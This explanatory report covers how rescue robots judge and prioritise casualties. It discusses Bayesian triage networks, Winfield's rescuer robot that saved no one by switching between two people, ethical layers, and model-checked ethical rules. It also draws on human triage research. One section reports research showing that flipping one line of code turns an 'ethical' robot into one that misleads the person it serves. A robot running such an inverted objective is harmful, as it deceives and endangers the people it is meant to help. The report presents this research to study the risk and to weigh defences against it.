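A robot may see blood but not the wound, or hear speech but not see the face. Carnegie Mellon's Team Chiron used a Bayesian network to combine such fragments. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, with arrows showing which ones directly affect the probabilities of others. Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage*, built and used theirs as follows:

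1. The engineers asked three experts in emergency medicine, each with more than ten years of field experience, which signs matter most and how they are related.
2. They drew a point, or node, for each sign, such as severe bleeding or alertness of the eyes. They added an arrow from one node to another where the first sign makes the second more or less likely.
3. They gave each node a table with the probability of each of its possible values, depending on the nodes whose arrows lead to it. Strong links got probabilities of 0.8 to 0.95 and moderate ones 0.4 to 0.6. For a casualty with a head wound, for example, they set the probability of closed eyes at 0.7.
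4. The experts checked the draft and pointed out gaps, and the engineers adjusted the tables by hand.
5. On the course, separate programs looked for each sign. The network took in whatever they found and calculated the probabilities of the signs they had missed.

The calculation uses the rule

*P*(*X*₁, …, *X*ₙ) = *P*(*X*₁ | parents of *X*₁) × … × *P*(*X*ₙ | parents of *X*ₙ)

where the parents of a sign are the nodes whose arrows lead to it. The rule keeps the tables small, because each sign needs probabilities only for the combinations of its own parents. An update took less than a thousandth of a second, so even a very small computer could run the network without a link.

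The engineers set the probabilities by hand because they had no suitable data on mass casualties. The probabilities therefore reflect three experts' opinions, and nobody has checked them against a large set of real patients. The version they tested also used each program's answer without a measure of how likely it was to be correct. A false alarm about an amputation could therefore make the network wrongly infer severe bleeding too. Rusiecki and colleagues saw no such chain of errors in their tests, but they warn that it could happen.

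### How much did the network help?

The team tested the system at the contest's first event, in September 2024, on 20 casualties in two runs. Each casualty had nine signs to report, which makes 180 possible findings.

| Sign | Robot alone: correct / attempted | With network: correct / attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Severe bleeding | 6 / 12 | 12 / 19 |
| Breathing difficulty | 5 / 6 | 16 / 19 |
| Head injury | 0 / 0 | 15 / 19 |
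| Torso injury | 0 / 0 | 11 / 19 |
| Leg injury | 8 / 14 | 11 / 19 |
| Arm injury | 3 / 14 | 8 / 19 |
| Eyes | 0 / 1 | 8 / 19 |
| Movement | 0 / 0 | 8 / 19 |
| Speech | 3 / 8 | 7 / 19 |
| All signs | 25 / 55 | 96 / 171 |

The system correctly identified 53% of all possible findings, up from 14%, largely because it attempted 95% of them instead of 31%. Its accuracy on the findings it attempted rose only from 46% to 56%. If accuracy had stayed the same, the extra attempts would still have produced about 53 of the 71 additional correct findings.

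The robots' own programs did not report on head injuries for any casualty, so the system inferred all 15 correct answers from other signs and the experts' probabilities. If most of the casualties had no head wound, a program that always answered "normal" might have done just as well. Rusiecki and colleagues compared the system with random guessing, which it beat on every sign. Given the number of possible answers, random guessing would be right about 39% of the time. Always giving the most common answer would have been a harder baseline to beat.

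The contest also encouraged guessing in 2024, because it didn't penalize wrong answers. By 2025, DARPA was deducting points for most of them. A cut-off robot needs to track which findings it has observed and which it has inferred, because a closer look is more useful when the finding was inferred.

The published results leave out a third run, because hardware failed before the robots set off. DARPA lists 71, 53 and 28 points for Chiron's three runs that year. The two published runs therefore show how the system performs under favorable conditions.

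### What a second reading adds

How much a single reading should change the robot's estimate depends on how common the injury is and how often the detector is wrong. Suppose 20% of casualties have severe bleeding, and a detector finds it in 80% of those who have it but wrongly reports it in 10% of those who don't. These figures are invented, and the detector in this example is much more accurate than the Pennsylvania team's measurements.

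The probability of severe bleeding is 67% after a positive reading and about 5% after a negative one, calculated with Bayes' rule as in the earlier room-scanning example.

Now suppose a second, independent detector of the same quality also reports bleeding. The 67% becomes the new starting point:

0.67 × 0.8 / (0.67 × 0.8 + 0.33 × 0.1) ≈ 0.94

Two positive readings thus raise the probability to 94%. If the second reading is negative, the probability drops to 31%, still above the original 20%.

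The 94% figure holds only if a false alarm from the first detector doesn't make one from the second more likely. Two readings from one camera don't meet this condition, because a red scarf that looks like blood in one picture will probably look like blood in the next, taken from the same place in the same light. If the second reading always repeats the first, it adds no information and the probability stays at 67%. If the second picture repeats a false alarm 70% of the time and a correct detection 95% of the time, two positive readings give a probability of only 73%.

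A robot that treated every camera frame as an independent reading could become certain very quickly. At 30 frames per second, ten frames take a third of a second, and they would leave only about a one in 270 million chance that the casualty is not bleeding. Looking from the other side or using a different kind of sensor helps more than taking more pictures from the same place. The designers can also add a node to the network for a shared cause of error, such as bad light or red clothing, so that one mistake doesn't count many times.

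A robot's accuracy also depends on how it combines its readings. The Pennsylvania robots took two views of each casualty and reported an injury if either view showed one. With the invented detector and independent views, that rule would find 96% of bleeding casualties instead of 80%, but false alarms would rise from 10% to 19%. A positive report would then mean a 56% chance of bleeding. Medics can accept that because they will check the casualty themselves. A robot with one stretcher and no medic would do better to plan with the probability than with a yes-or-no report.

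### Sensors that soldiers already wear

A robot doesn't have to measure everything from a distance if people wear sensors before they are hurt. *ATRACT* (Ahmad, Pina and colleagues, 2026) describes a British system for soldiers that combines video from a drone with a chest strap that measures heart rate, breathing, posture and movement. The system is meant to rate injuries as low, mild or severe, and a person makes the final decision.

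The published test was much simpler than that. Healthy cadets acted out an arm injury, a head injury, limping and collapsing, and also ran and crawled uninjured. The best version recognised 85.7% of these actions. Nearly all the accuracy figures in the paper are multiples of one seventh, which suggests the test set had only about seven recordings. If so, the best version got six of them right, and one more mistake would have lowered its accuracy to 71.4%, the same as the version that used only video.

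The cadets were also healthy, so their hearts did not behave like those of wounded people. The team adjusted the cadets' readings with a program trained on intensive-care patients' records, matching an arm injury with bleeding and a collapse with cardiac arrest. The test therefore shows that software can tell some acted movements apart, but it gives very little evidence about whether software can judge how badly someone is hurt. Ahmad and colleagues say the system is still limited for battlefield use.

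ATRACT also depends on a link to a base station, which combines data from the drone and the chest straps. The straps have a range of about 300 yards. If the link failed, the drone would have no assessment to act on. Civilians in a collapsed building would not be wearing the straps, though a few might have fitness watches.

### From a finding to a rescue order

Even if a robot read every sign correctly, it would not have the figures used in the three-casualty example. "Urgent, airway" means that someone needs help within 10 minutes, but it doesn't give their chance of survival if help comes after 8 minutes or after 20. To use the planning methods described earlier, designers would need data linking each combination of signs to survival over time. Chiron's engineers could not find suitable data even for the signs themselves. As an earlier section showed, rough estimates may be good enough if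 errors don't change the robot's first trip.

Wrongly classifying someone as dead is more serious, because it can remove that person from the plan. The contest's definition of "deceased" relies on the robot detecting no vital signs or response, and sensors can miss breathing. Suppose 30% of unresponsive casualties are dead, and the sensors miss the breathing of 20% of those who are alive. Out of 100 unresponsive casualties, the robot would detect no breathing in 44, and 14 of those, almost one in three, would be alive.

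Human rescuers misjudge casualties too, but a medic who follows a robot's black pin can check for a pulse. A cut-off robot has nobody to do that. If it has enough battery, it can limit the harm by putting people who seem dead at the end of its route instead of leaving them out. In the three-casualty example, wrongly judging B dead and leaving B behind would reduce the expected number of survivors from 1.6 to 0.8. Fetching B last would still give B a 0.4 chance of survival, for an expected total of 1.2.

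## What happens when a robot with an ethical rule must save two people?

A robot can locate two people and assess how much danger each is in, yet save neither because it keeps switching between them. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, saw this happen in 2014 when he and two colleagues gave a small robot a rule for protecting people. The robot always succeeded when one person was in danger, but when two were, it saved nobody in 14 of 33 trials.

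Researchers have since written more elaborate rules for robots and proved that some of their programs always follow them. Such a proof would not have prevented the Bristol robot's failure, because the robot was following its rule at the time.

### The consequence engine

In *Towards an ethical robot* (2014), Winfield, Blum and Liu used e-pucks, which are simple wheeled robots, in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres. One robot was the rescuer. Another stood in for a person and drove straight towards a virtual hole, a 60-centimetre square that it could not detect. The rescuer could not carry the other robot, so it had to drive into that robot's path and make it turn to avoid a collision.

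The rescuer chose its moves with a consequence engine, a program that simulates possible actions before the robot takes one. Every half second, the engine went through these steps:

1. It took the position and direction of each robot from a tracking system.
2. It simulated about 30 possible moves for the rescuer, each for 10 seconds ahead, on the assumption that the "person" would keep going straight.
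3. It scored how dangerous the result of each move would be for the rescuer and for the person.
4. It applied an if-then rule to the scores to find the acceptable moves.

The paper illustrates the scoring with four moves. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a slow collision and 10 means a fall into the hole.

| Rescuer's move | Danger to rescuer | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
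| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person would be equally safe whatever the rescuer did, the rule lets the rescuer choose any move that is safe for itself. Otherwise, the rescuer must choose a move with the lowest danger score for the person. Here the rescuer must go right and risk a collision, although two other moves would be perfectly safe for it.

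The real robot used a continuous version of these scores. Places nearer its own goal scored better, and when somebody was in danger, places nearer that person got a larger bonus.

The rule resembles the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a person or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The second law requires robots to obey people and the third requires them to protect themselves, but neither applies when following it would break an earlier law. Winfield and colleagues did not claim that an ethicist would call their robot ethical.

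Their robot also depended heavily on its Wi-Fi link. The e-puck's computer was too weak to run the simulation, so the consequence engine ran on a laptop, and the robot's information about the hole came only from the laptop and the tracking system. Without Wi-Fi, the robot would have had little more than its short-range obstacle sensors.

### One person in danger, then two

In the first set of trials, the rescuer drove to its goal alone and avoided the hole every time. In the second, it also had to protect one person and succeeded every time. In a typical run, it intercepted the person 1.6 seconds after detecting the danger, then continued to its goal.

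For the third set, the team added a second "person" and started both at the same distance from the hole. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gives the results of the 33 runs:

| People saved | Runs |
|---|---|
| Neither | 14 |
| One | 16 |
| Both | 3 |

The robot saved 22 of the 66 people at risk. If it had saved exactly one in every run, the total would have been 33. Winfield says there was clearly time to save one person in the runs where the robot saved neither. In one such run, it had nearly five seconds between detecting the danger to both people and missing its last chance to save either. It started towards one person, turned almost immediately towards the other, and lost the time it needed to reach either.

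The rescuer robot did as well as it did mainly because of random variation. The robots never started at exactly the same time and place, so the rescuer's consequence engine sometimes detected the danger to one person first. The rescuer then went to that person, and in three runs it still had time to save the other.

### Why the robot switched

When two people were in equal danger, the if-then rule allowed the robot to rescue either one. The rule permitted every move with the lowest danger score, and both rescues were equally good by that standard. The choice then depended on small differences in the scores, which changed every half second as the robots moved.

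The engine also had no memory and started afresh each time, so it gave no preference to a person the robot was already on its way to save. This helped when only one person needed saving, because frequent fresh starts corrected errors in earlier predictions as the robot got closer, but with two people it let the robot abandon a rescue for no good reason.

Winfield and colleagues decided not to add a rule for choosing between the two people because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. Their concern is reasonable if the rule ranks one life above the other. But a rule that only makes the robot finish one of two equally good rescues doesn't require anyone to rank the people, and it seems unlikely that anyone would object to it.

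### Three ways to stop the switching

The three-casualty example also has a tie if A's chance of survival by minute 20 is 0.8 instead of 0.3. Fetching A first then gives 1.6 expected survivors (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4), and so does fetching B and C first (0.8 + 0.8 + 0).

Suppose the route to A and the route to B and C split at the entrance, so a robot that changes its plan has to drive back there. Suppose also that the robot re-estimates A's chance every minute, and that sensor noise makes the estimate alternate between 0.85 and 0.75. Starting with A looks better at 0.85 (1.65 to 1.6), and starting with B looks better at 0.75 (1.6 to 1.55). A robot that compares only these totals, without counting the time it has already spent, will turn around every minute and never reach anyone.

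| What the robot does | Expected survivors |
|---|---|
| Picks either plan and keeps to it | 1.6 |
| Drives towards A for one minute, turns back, then fetches B and C | 1.2 |
| Loses more than 10 minutes by turning back and forth, then fetches all three | 0.8 |
| Never stops switching | 0 |

The robot should at least recalculate from where it is now. After one minute on the way to A, continuing gives 1.6 expected survivors and turning back gives 1.2, so it should turn back only if A's chance has fallen below 0.4. Recalculating this way prevents the switching in this example. It works less well for casualties who decline gradually, because turning back after a few seconds barely lowers their chances, and noise can still change the robot's choice several times before it has gone far.

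The robot could require a new plan to be better by a minimum margin before switching to it. In the example, noise shifts the comparison by 0.05 in either direction, so a margin of 0.1 would keep the robot on course. But the margin must not be too large. If the robot learns after one minute that A has died, continuing gives 0.8 and turning back gives 1.2. That difference of 0.4 is below a margin of 0.5, so with that margin the robot would drive on to recover A's body while B and C got worse.

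*An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) describes a later robot whose program enforced the best option only if it beat the next best by a margin of at least 0.2. Taken literally, this rule enforces neither of two tied options, so a robot waiting at the entrance in the example would stay there. Vanderelst and Winfield tested the robot with only one person in danger, so this problem could not show up. A margin should make it harder for a robot to change its plan without preventing it from starting one.

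The robot could choose between tied plans at random. This gives both sides an equal chance, which some philosophers consider a matter of fairness. But the robot must draw only once, or it could keep switching plans. If it drew every half second, as often as the Bristol robot re-evaluated its options, the chance of getting the same answer ten times in a row would be 1 in 512. The robot also has to treat nearly equal scores as a tie, because noisy estimates are almost never exactly equal.

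A reader of Winfield's blog post pointed out that Asimov had thought of this. In his novel *The Robots of Dawn*, a robot that faces two equally bad outcomes picks one at random and sticks to it.

**A commitment rule** holds the robot to its choice unless new information is important enough to reopen it. The designers could list the reasons for reopening it in advance, for example that the casualty has died, the way is blocked or another robot has already brought the casualty out. A slightly different estimate of A's chance would not be on the list. The rule also prevents repeated random draws, since the robot commits to the first one. The list may be incomplete, so it makes sense to add a margin that covers unexpected changes.

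Winfield and colleagues did not test any of these remedies in their two-person trials. A commitment rule would probably have saved at least one person in most of the 14 failed runs, because the robot failed to save those people by switching between them, not by moving too slowly.

### The ethical layer

For their 2017 experiments, Vanderelst and Winfield used two Nao robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall. They added what they call an ethical layer, a separate program that checks each action the robot's ordinary controller proposes before the robot carries it out. One part of the layer simulates each action and another scores the predicted result. Keeping the layer separate lets engineers test it on its own and use it as a last safeguard if the controller proposes a harmful action.

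About once a second, the layer considered at most five options: the two fixed goals in the arena and three points on the other robot's predicted path. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) notes that the earlier e-puck engine had evaluated every move on a grid, while this layer evaluated only a sample. Vanderelst and Winfield defend the small number by citing research suggesting that people consider only two or three strategies at a time. Considering few options keeps the robot quick, but the layer can't choose a good option that it hasn't considered.

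Four experiments tested whether the robot respected the order of Asimov's laws:

| Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| Its own goal was dangerous, and nobody had given it an order | It went to the safe place |
| The "person" ordered it to go to the dangerous place | It obeyed |
| The person walked towards danger | It blocked the way, although this took it close to the danger |
| The person ordered it to go elsewhere, then walked towards danger | It blocked the way first, then carried out the order |

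The robot behaved as intended in all four, but the set-up was easy. It could walk at 8 centimetres a second, while the person could walk at only 3. The robot also inferred where the person was going from their gaze, which worked well because the person had only two possible destinations and looked straight at one of them. In a collapsed building, a robot would have much less information about where casualties were going.

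### Changing one line of code

Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed how easily someone could turn such a robot against the person it was meant to help. They used a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Two spots on the floor served as buttons, and the robot knew which was right, but the "person" didn't. The robot could go to either button, point to either one, or do nothing.

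The ethical layer predicted where the person and the robot would end up after each action. It then calculated a score *q* for each of them, using their distance *d* in metres from the wrong button:

*q* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

The score is close to 0 at the wrong button, 0.5 at a distance of 25 centimetres, and close to 1 farther away. As the 2016 preprint, Vanderelst and Winfield's *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, explains, one line then determined which score the robot tried to make as large as possible:

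| Version | Value the robot maximized | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The person's score | It pointed to the right button if the person headed for the wrong one |
| Competitive | Its own score | It went to the right button itself and ignored the person |
| Aggressive | The person's score with a minus sign | It pointed to the wrong button if the person headed for the right one |

All three versions needed the same ability to predict what the person would do. Vanderelst and Winfield infer that anyone who builds an ethical robot has also done most of the work of building a harmful one. They worry most about hackers, but also about dishonest manufacturers and users who change the settings. They concede that robots without explicit ethical rules can also be attacked, but rules that concentrate a robot's behaviour in a few lines of code are easier to attack.

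The preprint still supported ethical robots, provided that laws prevented their misuse. By 2018, the conclusion was that the risk raised "serious doubts" about putting ethical decisions into safety-critical robots at all.

The argument also applies to robots that are not described as ethical. The scheduling method described earlier picks the rescue order with the highest expected number of survivors. If the sign of that number were reversed, the method would pick the order with the lowest. In the original three-casualty example, that order is A, B, C, with 1.1 expected survivors instead of 1.6. An observer might not notice anything wrong, because "most severe first" would give the same order. Leaving ethics out of the program would therefore not remove the risk unless the robot also stopped choosing between people.

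As a possible defence, Vanderelst and Winfield consider having robots confirm their ethical rules with a secure server. In the preprint, a robot that fails this check shuts down, while in the 2018 version it continues without its ethical rules. A robot that has lost its link can't reach the server, so it would lose either its ability to act or its rules just when it has to choose alone. A rescue robot would need a check that works offline, such as comparing its rules with a protected copy on board before each mission.

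### Asimov's first law in software

Master's students at the University of Bergen and their supervisor tried to turn Asimov's first law into a working program (Alvarez, Berge et al., 2017, *Implementing Asimov's First Law of Robotics*). They had a simulated robot protect a simulated person on a 15-by-15 grid with lava on some squares. To do this, they first had to define the law's terms, and they chose stepping onto lava as "harm" and not trying to stop the person as "inaction".

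The robot could detect which way the person was facing and how close the lava was, but not where the person was going, so the team set a distance at which the robot should step in. In one test, the robot tried to stop a person whose route ran close to the lava but never touched it. A shorter distance would have led to fewer false alarms, but the robot might have reacted too late to a real danger.

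The robot did not break the first law by blocking someone on a safe route, because the law doesn't protect people's freedom to go where they like. Alvarez and colleagues point out that a robot could obey the law by never letting its owner leave the house. Adding the second law wouldn't help, because the robot would ignore an order to let go if it believed the person was in danger. They also ask whether a robot that tries to save someone and fails has broken the law. The law makes no allowance for the risk of failure, but a rescue robot can rarely offer more than a good chance of success.

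The second scenario had two people on a smaller grid. The program rated anyone one square from the lava as in high danger and anyone two squares away as in low danger, and the robot went to the person in greater danger first. If both were in equal danger, it went to whoever came last in the program's list. This rule settles ties firmly, and the two broad danger levels keep small changes from affecting the choice. But a person's place in a list has nothing to do with their need for help. In a real rescue, the list might follow the order in which the robot found people, so in a tie it would always help the last person found first.

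The team ran both scenarios many times but does not give success rates, so its results show what can go wrong but not how often. The robot also never had to choose between saving a person and saving itself, because its route planner always avoided lava.

### Ranked principles and proof

Testing covers only the situations somebody has thought of. A model checker is a program that examines every possible run of another program, or of a simplified model of it, and checks whether a stated property always holds.

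Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, applied this to a program that chooses between plans by ranking ethical principles. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, repeat the definitions, which they had used for an uncrewed aircraft. An ethical principle *E*φ means that the program treats it as unethical to cause φ to be false or to let it become false. For example, φ might be "nobody is injured". An ethical policy is a pair

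*Pol* = ⟨𝔼, ≥⟩

where 𝔼 is a finite set of principles and ≥ ranks them by how bad it is to violate each one. Two principles may have the same rank. The program then chooses as follows:

1. It works out which principles each available plan would violate, according to its current beliefs.
2. If some plans violate none, it chooses one of those.
3. If every plan violates something, it chooses the plan with the least serious violation.

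Dennis and colleagues proved that their program always chooses the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". This proof is an advantage over the e-puck experiment, where 33 runs could give only an indication of how often the robot would fail.

The proof does not show whether the ranking is good. Suppose the robot's designers in the original three-casualty example, where A's chance is 0.3, rank two principles. The more serious one forbids letting a casualty lose their last chance of survival, and the less serious one forbids letting anyone's chance fall. Fetching A first violates only the less serious principle, because B and C still have a 0.4 chance each. Any other order leaves A with no chance and violates the more serious one. The robot therefore fetches A first, and a model checker could prove that it always will, even though no other order has fewer expected survivors.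 Someone might still defend that order because it gives A a chance, but they would need an ethical argument.

### A proof that left one person at risk

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, also rebuilt Winfield's consequence engine in a form a model checker could handle. They replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. At each step, each of the two "people" had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The robot could reach any square in one move, but only in a straight line.

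The first check covered the whole simulation. If the robot believed that a person was in danger and that it had a safe path to them, that person never fell into the hole. The second check covered the engine by itself, with four possible actions and every combination of four bad outcomes for each action, which makes 65,536 cases. In all of them, the engine chose an action that would put a person in the hole only if every other action would do the same.

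A second program, PRISM, calculated that across the whole simulation the first person never fell and the second fell in 71.9% of cases. The engine treated both people as equally important, so this difference did not come from a decision about who mattered more. When several moves were equally good for the people, the robot took the one that brought it closest to its own goal. Its first move was therefore always to the same far corner, and whenever both people moved towards the hole together, the hole lay between the robot and the second person.

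A tie-break that looked harmless made one person safe and exposed the other to most of the danger, even though every property the team had proved remained true. The team notes that the outcome would have been different if the robot had chosen at random between equally good squares. Their calculation also shows that designers can find such a problem by computing each person's risk separately, instead of checking only that the robot minimizes the total harm.

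### What else a proof can miss

The phrase "to the best of its beliefs" means that the proof does not cover errors in the robot's information. In workshop slides, Fisher explains that verifying the decision-making program shows what a system tries to do and why, rather than what it does. A robot that wrongly believes B is dead can leave B behind and still satisfy the proof. The previous section described how easily a robot could make this mistake.

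The 2015 engine also looked only one action ahead. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that it could choose an acceptable action that leaves it with only bad choices. In the three-casualty example, a robot that evaluates only its first trip can't predict that going to A first will make it late to both B and C.

The property they proved also doesn't rule out the switching in Winfield's trials. When two rescues are equally good, the robot is permitted to turn from one person to the other each time. It can keep switching until both fall in, and the model checker would find no violation. To catch this, designers would have to check a property that covers a whole run, such as that a robot that has set out towards someone doesn't turn back unless its information has changed significantly.

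Even people who know the method well can overlook what their rules imply. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that was supposed to get people out during a fire at night. It followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that forbids, among other things, using something bad as a means to something good. The developers gave people's safety a value of +10 and switched-on lights a value of −1, because lights use electricity. People needed the lights to see their way out, so the lights counted as a bad means to a good end. The program therefore ruled out the evacuation, although the total value would have been +9.

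A rescue robot could make the same mistake. If its designers gave a small negative value to moving an injured person, the same rule would stop it from carrying anyone out. The developers of the smart home could not agree on a solution at first. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the electricity use as a side effect of the lights, which would permit the evacuation.

They conclude that having the people affected read and approve a set of rules isn't enough, because the rules for the smart home looked reasonable too. They suggest also checking specific scenarios in which people agree on the right answer. For the smart home, this means checking that it always evacuates people during a fire, day or night. For a rescue robot, designers could check that it never leaves the building empty-handed when it could safely bring out a living casualty. Such checks can find a bad rule without settling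 the hard cases.

The ethical Turing test, an alternative to formal proof, compares a robot's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025), which deals with risk-based ethical decisions, describes this older proposal. In the tied version of the three-casualty example, an ethicist might accept either plan, so a robot would pass whichever one it chose. The test would be more informative if the ethicist watched the whole mission, because each of the Bristol robot's choices was defensible and its failure became visible only over several seconds.

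## How do people choose under the same constraints, and how do programmed rules compare?

Fire commanders, soldiers and medics often face the same kind of choice as a cut-off robot, with little time, poor information and nobody to ask. Experienced people seldom compare options at such moments. They recognise the kind of situation they are in and do what usually works, which makes them quick and helps them notice when something is wrong. But different people judge the same casualty differently, which is one reason emergency services use triage protocols. A robot with a programmed rule avoids that variation, but it won't detect that the rule doesn't fit unless somebody has programmed it to check.

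### How fire commanders decide

The psychologist Gary Klein wanted to know how people make life-or-death decisions in seconds. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience about 32 incidents, most of them difficult or unusual. They identified 156 decisions in which an officer could have acted differently. The officers made about 78% of these decisions in less than a minute.

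The officers rarely thought they had made a decision at all, although the researchers had expected to hear about decisions they found hard. At 127 of the 156 decision points, the officers recognised a familiar type of situation and knew what to do. They compared two or more options at 18 points at most, and eight of those came from a fire at an oil pumping station that lasted nearly a week and was unlike anything the local crews had fought before.

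Klein and colleagues called this a recognition-primed decision. It works roughly like this:

1. The commander matches the scene to a familiar type, using signs such as the colour of the smoke.
2. The type suggests a usual action and what should happen next.
3. If the commander has doubts about the action, they imagine carrying it out.
4. If it fails in imagination, they adjust it or think of another. They carry out the first one that seems to work.

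One officer had to rescue a semi-conscious woman who had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging from the metal supports of a sign. Two of his crew were holding on to her there. He first considered the standard harness, but it fastens from the front. She was face down, and turning her over would have endangered her and the crew. A rescue strap had the same problem. Then he remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fasten from behind with a single buckle. He considered all three options in less than a minute.

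The belt was made for a firefighter in a thick coat, and the woman slipped through it. Luckily, a crew on a ladder below caught her. The officer realised only afterwards that he could have secured her with a rope.

People who test one option at a time find a plan that seems to work but may not be the best. In the three-casualty example, a commander who thinks of "most severe first" can imagine reaching A in time and finding B and C still alive. The commander would have to compare this plan with another order, as the scheduling program does, to see that it has the fewest expected survivors, 1.1 instead of 1.6.

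The interviews can't show how good the officers' decisions were, because Klein and colleagues set out to study how the officers made them, though they did find some errors of judgement. The interviews also relied on the officers' memories of incidents, some more than five years old. When an officer could not name an alternative, the researchers asked what a novice might have considered, and sometimes they had to suggest an option themselves.

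### Noticing that something is wrong

Recognition also helps experts when a situation isn't what it seemed. One officer in the study led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire, at the back. The water did less than he expected, and the house became very hot and strangely quiet. He had no idea why, but he ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the fire's source was in the basement.

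Klein and colleagues attribute this to the officer's experience, though he credited a sixth sense. In the fires he knew, heat, noise and the effect of water were related in a familiar way, and this fire didn't fit that pattern. He noticed the mismatch before he knew what was causing it.

A robot could do something similar if it predicted what its sensors should show next and replanned when they showed something very different. This can work even if the designers didn't foresee a fire in the basement, but they need to give the robot good predictions for the normal case, and a robot that has seen few real rescues will have poor ones. The robot also needs a safe action for when it doesn't know what is wrong. The fire crew left the building, but a robot that leaves may abandon the casualties.

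### Soldiers and the commander's intent

Soldiers who lose contact with their commander may find that the situation has changed since they received their orders. Armies therefore tell them the purpose of an operation as well as their part in it. The US Army calls this the commander's intent, which by its definition "succinctly describes what constitutes success for the operation" (quoted in From the Green Notebook's *Commanders As Communicators*, 2017). Subordinates who know it can drop a task that no longer serves the purpose and find another way to achieve it.

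In *Initiative and Intent*, Ryan traces the need for initiative to the 18th century, when armies began to spread out and move faster, so commanders had to leave more decisions to others. For modern commanders, the Modern War Institute's *The Commander's Path to Victory* recommends replacing a long list of tasks with one critical action and the reason for it.

This sounds like a good model for advance instructions. A robot with orders to fetch B has nothing to go on after it has brought B out, whereas "bring out as many people alive as you can" still applies to A and C. But people often misjudge what their commander wants. Shattuck, in *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*, tested this in four US Army battalions:

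1. Each battalion commander wrote orders for a defensive battle, including a statement of intent.
2. Four company commanders under each of them had a week to study the orders and write their own.
3. Each company commander then received two reports of unexpected events. In one, the company could not complete its mission but could still serve the battalion's aims. In the other, it had finished easily and had to decide what to do next.
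4. The battalion commanders, who had already said what they expected, judged the answers.

The company commanders' decisions matched their battalion commander's intent in 17 of 32 cases, or 53%. Three of those matched only by luck, because the company commander had misread the situation. In three others, the decision differed substantially from what the battalion commander wanted, but he accepted it because the thinking was along the right lines. If these six are not counted as matches, the rate falls to 34%. How long the two commanders had worked together, from one week to 21 months, made no clear difference.

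Those who failed generally did not refer to the statement of intent. Some kept to their assigned mission even when events elsewhere threatened its purpose, and others would not act without more information. A robot with a fixed task list would make the first mistake every time, and one that always waits to regain contact with its operators would make the second.

In some cases, the two commanders also disagreed about the meaning of military terms such as "delay". A robot's designers can prevent this only by agreeing with its operators on what each term means before the mission. For example, the phrase "as many people alive as you can" leaves open whether someone who reaches the exit alive but dies an hour later counts as saved. Shattuck also found that officers disagreed about what a statement of intent should contain, with some wanting two elements and others five.

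### How accurate is human triage?

Medics usually have a triage protocol to follow, such as START, but they can still misjudge a casualty's urgency. Rating it too high is called over-triage, and rating it too low is called under-triage. *Accuracy and Timeliness of Prehospital Global Triage System Protocols in Mass Disasters* explains that over-triage can overload hospitals with people who could have waited, and that under-triage delays care for people who can't wait.

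Over-triage and under-triage can both reduce the expected number of survivors in the three-casualty example. Suppose a fourth casualty, D, would survive without help, but the robot over-triages D and spends the first 10 minutes on them. It then brings B out at minute 20 and C at minute 30, so the expected number of survivors among A, B and C falls from 1.6 to 1.2. If the robot instead under-triages C and fetches A before C, the expected number is also 1.2.

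Accuracy varies widely between studies:

| Setting | Correct | Over-triaged | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,090 simulated casualties, START | 83.6% | 12.6% | 3.7% |
| British drill, Ten Second Triage | 80.3% | 13.1% | 6.2% |
| British drill, older British tool | 79.3% | 12.6% | 5.4% |
| Emergency departments, various methods | about 60% | not given | about 23% |
| 100 real trauma patients, START | 55% | 12% | 33% |

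The first row comes from *Factors affecting the accuracy of prehospital triage application and prehospital scene time*. The fourth comes from *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care*, which also reports that the American College of Surgeons accepts 5% under-triage and 25% to 35% over-triage for trauma patients. Triage came close to that standard in the drills but not with real patients.

The last row comes from *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents*, which summarises the study by Bhalla and colleagues described earlier. They applied START to patient records, so the rule itself, rather than a medic's haste or nerves, put the 33% in too low a category. A robot programmed to follow START perfectly would avoid the errors people make in applying the rule, but it would still make all the errors that come from the rule itself.

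Evidence from real disasters is scarce. *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel* describes how paramedics used the START triage method after a train crash. Passengers with worse outcomes had an 81% chance of being placed in a more urgent category than those with better outcomes, compared with 50% for guesswork, but many passengers were placed in a more urgent category than they needed. The paramedics identified every passenger who needed immediate care, but the margin of error for that result runs from 16% to 100%, which suggests there were only about two such passengers.

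### Why medics use protocols, and when they depart from them

*The Ten Second Triage Tool* (Park, Vassallo and colleagues, 2026) reports the British drill in the table. Ambulance crews, police officers and firefighters sorted 37 actors and manikins in a mock attack. The older tool requires responders to measure vital signs such as breathing rate. The new one replaces these measurements with quick checks, such as whether a casualty can walk or talk, and prompts responders to stop severe bleeding and open airways as they go.

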